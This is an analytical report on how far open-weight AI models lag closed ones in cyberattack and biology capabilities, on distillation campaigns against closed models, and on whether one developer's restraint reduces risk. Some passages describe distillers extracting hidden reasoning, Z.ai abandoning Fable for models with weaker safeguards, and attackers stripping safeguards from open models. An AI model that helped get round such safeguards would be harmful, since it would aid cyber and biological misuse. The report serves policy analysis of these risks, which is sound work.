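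In October 2026, Lee and Barry compared open and closed models on a version of the ECI restricted to cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). The best open-weight model by then, GLM-5.3, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the closed models around it scored 157 (GPT-5.4, March), 162 (GPT-5.5, April) and 165 (Mythos Preview, April). They caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

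Much of the difference between Epoch's lag of six to seven months and CAISI's four comes from the starting date of the count. Epoch counted back from mid-October, seven weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out. Counted from the release date, the same scores give a lag of about four and a half to five and a half months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports a similar lag of 5.7 months from Lyptus Research, which measured the length of the cyber tasks that models can do.

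Epoch AI's data do not show a clear difference between how far open-weight models lag in cyber and how far they lag in general capabilities. The cyber lag appears longer than Epoch's four-month estimate of the general lag, but that estimate used a generous rule for when an open-weight model counts as level with a closed one, and the strict rule gave six months. CAISI's data do show a clear difference, with a shorter lag in cyber, but they cover only one open-weight model.

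The Lyptus study also found that the length of cyber tasks closed models can do has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. With a lag of 5.7 months, the best open-weight model could therefore do tasks about half as long as the best closed model could. A larger token budget can matter more than this lag. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens per task instead of two million, the length of task it could do rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, equal to about ten months of progress at that rate. If open-weight models gain as much from a larger budget, a patient attacker using one could outperform a closed model with a small budget. GLM-5.2's stall after step 11, in runs of up to 100 million tokens, suggests that the gain has limits.

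For single skills, the best open-weight models of 2026 came out four to five and a half months after closed models of similar ability, and for long attacks the lag was about seven months or more. A model can cross OpenAI's Critical threshold either by exploiting flaws in many hardened systems or by carrying out a whole attack, so the shorter lag may determine how soon open-weight models cross it after closed ones do.

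### GLM-5.3 and sudden jumps

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2. According to the model card that Z.ai published with the download, both use the same base model, which is the result of the first and largest stage of training, and "every gain comes from post-training", the further training that follows. The scores below are also from the model card. The ExploitGym scores are the number of tasks solved out of 869, with six hours allowed for each.

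| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (building attacks) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

Z.ai labels the Mythos 5 column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", while eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attributes the CyberGym score to Mythos 5. Fable 5 is the version with stronger safeguards. If "fallback" means that a weaker model answered whenever those safeguards were triggered, the closed model without them could have scored higher, and GLM-5.3 would be further behind than it appears in the table.

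GLM-5.3's parity at finding flaws is also less significant than it appears, because CyberGym uses known vulnerabilities and no longer separates strong models well. GLM-5.2, a model from June, already scored 77.2% on it, only about seven points below the leading closed models. Tests of building attacks still separate strong models. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 15% of the tasks, Mythos 5 solved 28% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34%.

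GLM-5.3 compares better with closed models from the spring. GLM-5.2 scored three points lower on CAISI's version of ExploitBench than on Z.ai's, so the two sets of scores are roughly comparable. GLM-5.3's 54.4% is well above CAISI's score of 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and a little below its 57.2% for Mythos Preview. On this test, an open-weight model had almost caught up with Mythos Preview less than five months after Anthropic announced it.

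The size of the improvement in cyber capability matters as much as the level reached. In under two months, Z.ai more than doubled its score on ExploitBench and more than tripled the number of ExploitGym tasks its model could solve, without training a new base model. Axios reported that the company deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai also calls the cyber ability "emergent" and writes that it "developed faster than we expected", so the company seems to have aimed for the improvement and been surprised by how large it was.

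A developer can therefore go from well below a cyber threshold to near or above it between two routine releases. Six months is one of the testing intervals in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. A company that waited that long to retest GLM-5.2 would have done so in December, more than three months after GLM-5.3 became public.

A closed developer tracking the open models behind it has the same problem. Kimi K3, released in July, scored 32.2% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's table. A developer that used that score to estimate how long it had before open models caught up would have had little warning of GLM-5.3's 54.4% in August.

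GLM-5.3 also gives some support to the argument for judging open-weight models by what further training could add. Z.ai built it from GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June, and the result was much more capable of cyberattacks. Other organisations could have attempted the same training on their own copies. Few have the staff, practice environments or computing power to do it as well as Z.ai, and nobody has shown that an attacker did. But a state or a large company could arguably have obtained much of GLM-5.3's ability before August.

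### Closed results without an open match

Later closed models have scored well above any open-weight model. Mantell and Stewart report that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 171 on Epoch's cyber index, 11 points above GLM-5.3. No open-weight model had reached Mythos Preview's 165 by then either, so the lag at that level was already six months and still growing.

A later version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 did so in three, whereas GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through. The same version of Mythos Preview finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. No open-weight model has a published success on either, perhaps partly because testers have not yet published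 results for the newest open-weight models. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 in the same way, but the lag it reported in July came from models older than GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, against GLM-5.3's 54.4%, so the test can no longer measure the best models. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that the model scored only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on ExploitGym. The newer flaws may be harder, or models may benefit from having read about the older ones during training. If they do benefit, GLM-5.3 would also score below 54.4% on recent flaws. ExploitGym is probably the better comparison, with GPT-6 Astra at 42.4% and GLM-5.3 at 15%, though the two companies may have used different settings.

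Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra and concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, and that using it for attacks could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. The model solved all of Irregular's short challenges in network attack and vulnerability research, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94% and 85%, respectively. It hardly improved at evading detection, scoring 52% compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

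AISI published the newest and strongest result on 1 December 2026. Its earlier test networks contained vulnerabilities that designers had planted for models to find. For Zero Energy, described in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute built a company network, had its security design reviewed, and planted no vulnerabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The result shows what the model can do with its cyber safeguards switched off against a carefully designed network that no security team is watching. A mistake in the set-up also gave the model a head start. Despite these limits, the result led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to tell organisations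 to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

AISI also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, and it never succeeded. Since GPT-5.6 Sol is far ahead of GLM-5.3 at building attacks, GLM-5.3 would very probably fail as well. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below its Critical threshold but could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached it. As far as these tests show, open-weight models have passed the closed models of early spring 2026 but remain below the level that OpenAI treats as possibly Critical. How long they will stay below it is unknown, and the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is a reason not to assume that the time will match the average lag.

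### Biology

There is much less evidence on biology than on cyber. Nobody seems to have published a biology comparison of open and closed models as detailed as AISI's cyber comparison, which gives dates, scores and a lag in months.

The most thorough study is now more than a year old. In August 2025, before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to perform as well as possible on hazardous biology, assuming someone else would try the same after the release. They then compared the result with o3, a leading closed model, and with other companies' open-weight models. The fine-tuned model remained somewhat behind o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to what open-weight models could already do in biology, but not substantially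 advance it.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, OpenAI's closed frontier model, on questions about troubleshooting and the unwritten know-how of laboratory work. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, both already available for download, did about as well. OpenAI had released o3 in April 2025, so open-weight models nearly matched it on this one test in under four months. But the best open and closed models all scored within five points of the estimate for human experts. Scores this close are weak evidence of which model is more dangerous, and the lag could be longer on harder work.

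OpenAI's method is still the right one for an open-weight model because it measures what an attacker could do with the weights. But its results are for models that are now several generations old.

The most direct evidence for 2026 comes from the non-profit SaferAI, which tested GLM-5.2 on both cyber and biology. The Next Web reported that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on these tasks and refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, which serve legitimate research but could also help someone do harm. "A few months" is too vague to show whether the lag differs between biology and cyber. Refusals also make such comparisons difficult. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that the testers could not complete the cyber benchmark on it. Without the developer's help to switch safeguards off, an outside tester may measure a closed model's refusals without learning its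 capabilities.

The biology part of CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 measures only how often the model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than American models did, and in more detail, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. A model that answered every question badly would do poorly on this test of safeguards and still be of little use to an attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a related problem with models that design proteins. On a test called SPIKE-Bench, a language model's refusals were a poor guide to the risk of the proteins it produced.

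Developers of open-weight models have also published biology results, but they tend to compare their models with other open-weight models. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used public questions, private tests of dual-use skills and private tests closely tied to harmful agents. Meta's model did no better than Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick, so the company inferred that releasing it was unlikely to increase catastrophic risk. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares Beam with 12 open models, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, on tests that include molecular biology, virology and human pathogens. Its developers rate Beam's effect on biological risk as limited.

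These comparisons are suitable for judging marginal risk, but they cannot reveal a lag because they include no closed models. Each release could look harmless compared with the last while open-weight models as a group moved closer to the most capable closed models.

The tests are also weak. *BioTIER* (2026) finds that existing biosecurity benchmarks are often small or narrow, and most do not distinguish catastrophic risks from ordinary research that could be misused. Most leading companies run their own biology tests in private, so outsiders cannot repeat them on an open-weight model. Many benchmarks consist only of questions, whereas *ABC-Bench* (2026) has models carry out tasks such as designing DNA fragments and controlling laboratory robots. Even success at those tasks does not show how much a model would help a beginner in a real laboratory.

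The biology lag may behave differently from the cyber lag. *BioTIER* notes that Anthropic judged Opus 4.7 to be effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6 in biological risk. That same spring, the best closed models improved sharply at cyber attacks. If closed models improve slowly in biology, open-weight models can catch up sooner after each advance, even with no special effort. However, Z.ai had a commercial reason to train GLM-5.3 for security work, but companies may have less reason to train general models on hazardous biology. Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger.

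Without direct measurements, a developer has to use general capability as a rough guide. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both score higher on the ECI than GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Several companies added biological safeguards as a precaution that year. If biological capability has kept pace with general capability, then since at least June 2026 people have been able to download models at the level that prompted those safeguards.

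## How much distillation shortens the lag

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and developers of open-weight models can use it to learn from closed models. If distillation largely explains how quickly they catch up, a closed developer that holds a model back delays them too, because they can't train on its outputs. If it explains little, they will catch up at about the same time whatever the closed developer does.

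### What a student learns from a teacher

In the 2015 method that gave distillation its name, a student model learned to match the probability a teacher model gave to every possible answer. Closed developers' services do not return those probabilities in full, so outsiders cannot copy a closed model this way. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the word is now usually used more loosely, to mean training a weaker model on material written by a stronger one.

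In the simplest version, a developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers, throws out the poor ones and fine-tunes the student to reproduce the rest. The student learns how the teacher sets out answers, uses tools and approaches familiar problems. A developer can try to imitate the teacher in general or use all its queries to copy one valuable skill, such as coding. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) treats the narrower approach as a particular threat to companies that sell access to their models.

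The most useful thing to collect from a teacher model is its reasoning trace, the step-by-step working before an answer. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment that fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on maths problems. The model scored 3.4% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, after training on questions and final answers alone, and between 52% and 55% after training on traces written by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. On MATH, a harder set, the traces raised the score only from 11% to between 12% and 16%.

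The model scored under 1% on GSM8K before any fine-tuning, which suggests that it often failed to give answers in the expected form. Part of the large gain may come from learning that form. The small gain on MATH is consistent with the idea that imitation helps a student model use abilities it almost has but helps much less with problems well beyond it, though one small model is weak evidence.

The teacher can also act as a grader. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. A program can score maths and code. For work with no single right answer, a strong model can score each attempt against a list of criteria. The student can then learn from solutions the teacher didn't write, but only if it already produces good ones occasionally.

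Reinforcement learning also limits how much computing a follower can save by distilling. Lambert points out that the student model has to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the computing, and that another model's attempts cannot replace them. A company short of chips can have the teacher write the tasks and judge the attempts, but it still needs enough chips to generate those attempts. Neither method gives it a base model as good as the teacher's.

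Even good outputs are hard to use well. Lambert describes many cases in which training on a certain teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. But Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and Lambert attributes much of this to distillation from internal versions of Opus.

As that example shows, much distillation is authorised. Developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and some sell distillation as a service. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly lets anyone train other models on its outputs. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, distinguishes this from "adversarial" distillation, which a developer does without permission from the teacher model's owner. Anthropic's terms of service forbid it, and the company does not sell access to Claude in China.

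It is doubtful whether unauthorised distillation also breaks copyright law. The law firm Winston & Strawn noted, in an analysis cited by VentureBeat, that OpenAI's terms give users ownership of the outputs, so OpenAI probably holds no copyright in them. A breach-of-contract claim is simpler, but hard to enforce against a foreign company using false accounts.

### The allegations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 150,000, or less than 1% of the total.

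In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had run a larger campaign, using more than 25,000 accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). By September, Anthropic had raised its count for Alibaba again and added other companies. The figures below come from its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

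| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total, but not all of them were training data. By Anthropic's account, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies, keeping at least some of the exchanges for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Some accounts in the Alibaba campaign also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

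The table also leaves out exchanges that companies bought. Uren writes that resellers in China offer access to Claude at 70% to 90% below the official price, partly because they earn money by selling logs of customers' conversations to model developers. Anthropic says that SenseTime trained on such logs and that MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company.

OpenAI has made similar claims. In February it told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models and had used third parties to get round OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. On 30 September OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt, starting in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked part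 of the attempt to Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, as Johnson points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

In an advisory of 8 September, several American agencies named six Chinese companies and alleged that Moonshot had "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3, according to Caixin Global (2026). Anthropic's September report does not describe such extraction. It says that the customer requests Moonshot relayed went overwhelmingly to Opus models, and the only attempt against Fable it describes was by Z.ai, which abandoned it. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

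The accused companies have said little. None of the three had responded when TechInformed covered the February allegations. In June, Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, according to Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The fullest reply came from China's Ministry of Commerce, which called the American advisory groundless. According to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that independent researchers also objected in July that the claims about Kimi K3 lacked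 evidence, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

American companies have a stake in these claims. Anthropic campaigns for limits on chip sales to China and used the February disclosure to argue for them. Osmonbekov (2026) links the Alibaba dispute to Anthropic's prospects as a listed company and to whether it can defend its lead. Critics also see hypocrisy, since American developers trained on other people's work without permission. Fortune (2026) points to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

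The charge of hypocrisy has no bearing on whether the exchanges took place, and the companies' accounts of them are fairly credible. OpenAI and Google separately reported similar campaigns, and the Jamestown Foundation found Chinese research papers that openly discuss imitating the reasoning of Western models. Outsiders still cannot check the counts or the attribution to particular companies. There is more reason to doubt how much the followers gained, because a large effect would support the companies' case for tougher policy and they have published no measurements of it.

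### How much the followers gain

Lambert made the most careful public estimate, in response to the February figures. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. This was enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably, since Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens and he thought a set ten times larger would be reasonable. He judged the effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He did not think distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training, and he doubted that anyone could easily express its effect as a number of months.

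The later disclosures weaken one part of that argument, because lack of material is no longer a reason to expect a small effect. On Lambert's assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July was 80 times its total in February. His other reasons still apply, because a bigger collection does not make a teacher's outputs easier to use, and the student still needs its own practice.

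Wildeford and Bearman are more worried in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*. They argue that the gains compound, because a developer that distils a good coding model can use the result to write training data, build infrastructure and run experiments for its next model. They also think that distillation leads American policymakers to overestimate what Chinese companies can do alone. Yet they accept that the size of the effect is "unclear and disputed" and that Chinese companies make advances of their own. They explain how distillation could have a large effect, but they don't show that it has had one.

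Anthropic goes further and attributes rapid Chinese progress "in significant part" to distillation. In its September report, it says its own experiments found significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also says a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or cyber even when the exchanges hardly mention those subjects. If so, a developer cannot keep a dangerous ability from being copied just by having its model refuse questions about it, because the distilled model learns general reasoning from harmless exchanges and applies it elsewhere. The claim is plausible, but Anthropic gives no scores, model sizes or comparison with a model trained by other means.

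The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a lab gains from distillation. Between May and July, Alibaba held more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot, but Moonshot published the strongest open-weight models of both July and November. DSHR's Blog (2026) suggests that a follower needs fewer exchanges the closer it is to the frontier, citing DeepSeek's low count in February. An equally good explanation is that DeepSeek was hardly distilling Claude at the time.

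If distillation were the main thing keeping followers close, a large increase in it should have shortened the lag. Neither Dborin's average nor Epoch AI's figures show a clear narrowing, which fits a moderate effect better than a dominant one. This evidence is weak, because much of the increase in the counts may reflect better detection, closed models were also improving faster, and models trained on the exchanges from the summer of 2026 may not have appeared yet.

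### Other reasons followers catch up

Once researchers know that a method works, repeating it is much cheaper than finding it. Within weeks of DeepSeek R1's release, researchers at Berkeley said they had recreated OpenAI's reasoning model for $450, according to VentureBeat, and a team from Stanford and the University of Washington built a version for under $50 in computing credits. These small projects show how quickly a published idea spreads, although they do not match a leading model in all areas. Chinese developers contribute to this spread by publishing their methods and weights, which both followers and leaders can study.

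Followers' own training also helps them catch up. Lambert judges from Chinese companies' published research that they have excellent reinforcement learning systems despite their shortage of chips. Z.ai says GLM-5.3's gains came from post-training, but post-training can include distillation, and Anthropic alleges that it did in this case.

Followers would also catch up eventually without any help, because the computing needed to reach a given capability falls over time. If it falls by a factor of k each year and the follower has 1/R of the leader's computing, the follower reaches the capability log R / log k years after the leader. Just Security cites an estimate that the United States has 74% of the world's high-end AI computing and China 14%, a ratio of about five. If the computing needed also fell fivefold a year, which is an assumption for illustration, the lag would be one year. A measured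 lag of four to six months would then need further explanation, which could include distillation, published research and better use of chips. National totals are only a loose guide to how much computing one company can use for one model, so this calculation cannot show how much of the difference is due to distillation.

Staff who change employers also take methods to their new company. None of the accounts of the 2026 campaigns measures this, and Lambert says only that Chinese and Western companies have very similar access to talent. Staff moves matter for a pause because a researcher can take along what a company learned from an unreleased model, whereas distillation requires the model's outputs.

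### Pass-through

Pass-through is the fraction of a leader's delay that carries over to the followers. If a company holds a model back for six months and the matching open-weight model arrives three months later than it otherwise would have, pass-through is 0.5.

Pass-through also determines what a delay does to the published lag. Let L₀ be the lag from public release if the leader does not delay, D the length of the delay and p the pass-through. The published lag becomes

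L = L₀ − (1 − p) × D

If the normal lag is four months and the delay is three, the published lag falls to one month when p is 0 and two and a half months when p is 0.5, and stays at four months when p is 1. An analyst can observe the published lag (L) and the delay (D) but has to guess the normal lag (L₀), because no one sees when the open-weight model would have arrived without the delay.

A follower can depend heavily on distillation while pass-through remains low, because pass-through depends on whether the follower needs the particular model the leader is holding back. DSHR's Blog observes that distillers can spread their queries over every closed model with the ability they want. If three companies sell models of similar strength and one pauses, followers still have two teachers. If the pausing company is alone at the frontier, or if all the leading companies pause together, followers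 have no teacher at that level and pass-through should be higher.

GLM-5.3 is the best case available for studying how much distillation shortens the lag. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not open to the public. Anthropic says Z.ai's researchers turned public records of software flaws into practice puzzles, had another American company's leading model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions.

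Z.ai almost matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in under five months without learning from that model directly. So a restricted release by one company doesn't keep its followers from reaching a capability, though it may still have delayed Z.ai. With Mythos Preview as a teacher, Z.ai might have needed only three months.

Followers also seem to value the newest teacher model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests that an older Claude model would not have served as well.

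The effect also depends on what is delayed. Delaying or restricting a model's release keeps its outputs from distillers. Delaying internal use alone does not, since outsiders never see those outputs. Delaying training means the model does not exist yet, so staff cannot take its methods elsewhere and no one can publish them. A training delay should therefore have at least as high a pass-through as a release delay.

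Better evidence could narrow the range:

- A developer could train the same student twice, with and without a certain teacher's outputs, and convert the difference in scores into months at the frontier's recent pace. To measure pass-through for one company's pause, the second student would need access to the other closed models, as a real follower would have.
- Analysts could compare capabilities that a leader released at once with similar ones that it held back. One case like GLM-5.3 is not enough, because capabilities also differ in how hard they are to copy.
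- Sudden losses of access would help. American export controls, lifted on 30 June 2026, briefly cut nearly everyone off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The episode was probably too short to show up in the lag, and distillers could turn to other models.

Until someone does this work, any number is a judgement. If one company delays a release while rivals sell models of similar strength, pass-through is probably well under one half. If all the leading closed developers delay together, it could be considerably higher, though still below 1, because followers would continue to train and experiment on their own. How much risk a pause removes depends directly on this value.

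### Making outputs harder to learn from

A closed developer can also try to slow distillation without holding the model back. Anthropic looks for groups of accounts that send large numbers of similar prompts, shares warning signs with other companies, and asks suspicious users to prove their identity. These checks cause honest customers some trouble, and determined resellers can pass them. Uren describes agents who travel to low-income countries to recruit real people for in-person verification.

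Other defences change what the model returns. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning in place of the full trace. Since Fable 5.1, Anthropic has also stopped new accounts from editing the instructions and messages that come before Claude's reasoning, because distillers used such edits to expose it. Summaries make it harder for users to check how the model reached an answer, and the editing restriction takes away a flexible way for software developers to manage long conversations. Summaries also only partly protect against distillation. In *The Distillation Game*, student models trained on summaries still improved, though by less than with full traces.

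One proposed defence is to change the style of a model's answers so that a student model learns less from them. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) tested this by instructing a Google model to answer maths problems in four unusual styles, then measuring the loss of accuracy in both the teacher and the students. The teacher's accuracy matters because a defence that spoils the answers for paying customers is not worth having. Whether a defence works also depends on the attacker's resources, and one that holds against a few thousand queries may fail against millions. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) therefore rates attackers by how many queries they can send and how many different prompts they have. Anthropic caught one company sending over twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the company used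 the techniques that worked in a larger campaign.

Safeguards against misuse can also slow distillation. Z.ai first tried to learn cyber skills from Fable. By Anthropic's account, Fable's stronger safeguards degraded the attempt until Z.ai gave up and switched to Opus 4.6 and the other company's model, expressly because it thought their safeguards were weaker. The filters that a scaling commitment requires can therefore protect a dangerous skill from distillers as well as criminals, but the protection is only as strong as the safeguards on the least protected comparable model.

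Uren doubts that anything short of shutting everyone out would stop distillation, and Lambert expects every leading company to keep selling the API access that distillers use. Partly limiting distillation would still lengthen the lag. It would also lower pass-through, because followers who learn less from a released model lose less when its developer holds it back.

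## How much risk one developer's restraint removes

A closed developer that delays a model or adds safeguards to it prevents only the harm that would not have happened anyway. That may be very little if people can soon download an equally dangerous model, and some critics conclude that restraint by one company is futile. Whether they are right depends on the length of the lag, how fast defenders work, and which danger is in question.

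### Marginal risk

The reasoning behind this criticism comes from an older debate about open-weight models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defined the marginal risk of such models as how much they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or existing technology, such as web search, already make possible. For example, a model that gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia.

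Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst first identifies the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open-weight models. The analyst then presents evidence that the models add to the risk, estimates how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that those studies could not show how much risk open-weight models added, not that the risks were small.

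In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open-weight models in two cases. They found a considerable risk for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could adapt an open-weight image model to a particular person and run it on a phone. They found a low risk for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and there was no evidence that criminals had used open-weight models to find flaws. GLM-5.3 has made the second finding out of date, but the paper had stated that the finding assumed defenders would continue to have better access to the best flaw-finding tools. The lag can give defenders that advantage if closed developers give them access to their models.

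Marginal risk depends on what an analyst compares the model with. To a closed developer, releasing a new model may seem to add a lot of risk compared with today's open-weight models, but almost none compared with the open-weight models it expects in six months.

OpenAI used this kind of reasoning when it released gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) put more emphasis than in earlier OpenAI releases on how much the model added to existing technology, because the company could do little about misuse once the weights were public. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain the model but not build a similar one from scratch. They fine-tuned only OpenAI's model for harm, not rival open-weight models, so they probably overstated how much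 it added. They still found that it added little, which contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

### The futility argument

The futility argument applies the same reasoning to a closed developer's restraint. It needs five premises:

- An open-weight model with the same ability will follow within months.
- Attackers will use it as readily as they would have used the closed model.
- It will do as much harm when it arrives as an early release of the closed model would have done.
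- The leader's restraint does not change the date on which it arrives.
- Misuse is the only risk at stake.

If all five are true, restraint only postpones the harm by a few months. Companies also have reasons to want the argument to be true. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* mentions the competitive and geopolitical pressures that discourage any single developer from holding back.

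Recent experience mostly supports the claim that an open-weight model will follow within months. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI puts the cyber lag at six to seven months. A longer lag would weaken the claim, and a lag of several years would make it false. Whether the open-weight model has the same ability is less clear. GLM-5.3 broke into six releases of Firefox, but a similar attack on Chrome failed after Epoch AI had spent about $100,000, according to the Russian site LINUX.ORG.RU, which adds that better models might succeed. Restraint at the frontier protects targets that only frontier models can break, but only until open-weight models can break them too.

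Organised criminals would probably use an open-weight model at least as readily as a closed one, since they have no account to lose and nobody can monitor them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, is more cautious about other attackers, which it divides into ordinary users with ready-made jailbreaks, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams that can fully retrain a model, and actors with resources comparable to an AI developer's. It predicts that well-resourced actors will account for most misuse of the largest models, because these need a lot of computing power and expertise. But it notes that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. The lag hardly affects whether attackers can use an open model once it is released. If anything, more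 people can afford to run the model after a longer lag, because computing has become cheaper by then.

The claim that a later release does as much harm as an early one is more doubtful, because defenders can use the time in between. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He repeats a claim from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had become public in April. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, he had seen little public evidence of serious new harm.

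That evidence is weak because critical software was better defended by the time GLM-5.3 came out. Users of Mythos Preview had been looking for flaws in it for almost five months. September could have been quiet because Mythos was never very dangerous, or because defenders had used their time well.

October was less quiet, with a wave of critical flaws coming to light, including some in the programming language PHP and the software platform GitLab. People began to call the month "Black October". Lambert still largely stands by the earlier claim but is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive change that the whole software industry will have to make. The wave also suggests that six months of restricted release had left many serious flaws in place. In April, Lambert's newsletter had called a delay of 6 to 18 months before open developers reproduce a capability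 "a total blessing" (*Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that timing makes no difference.

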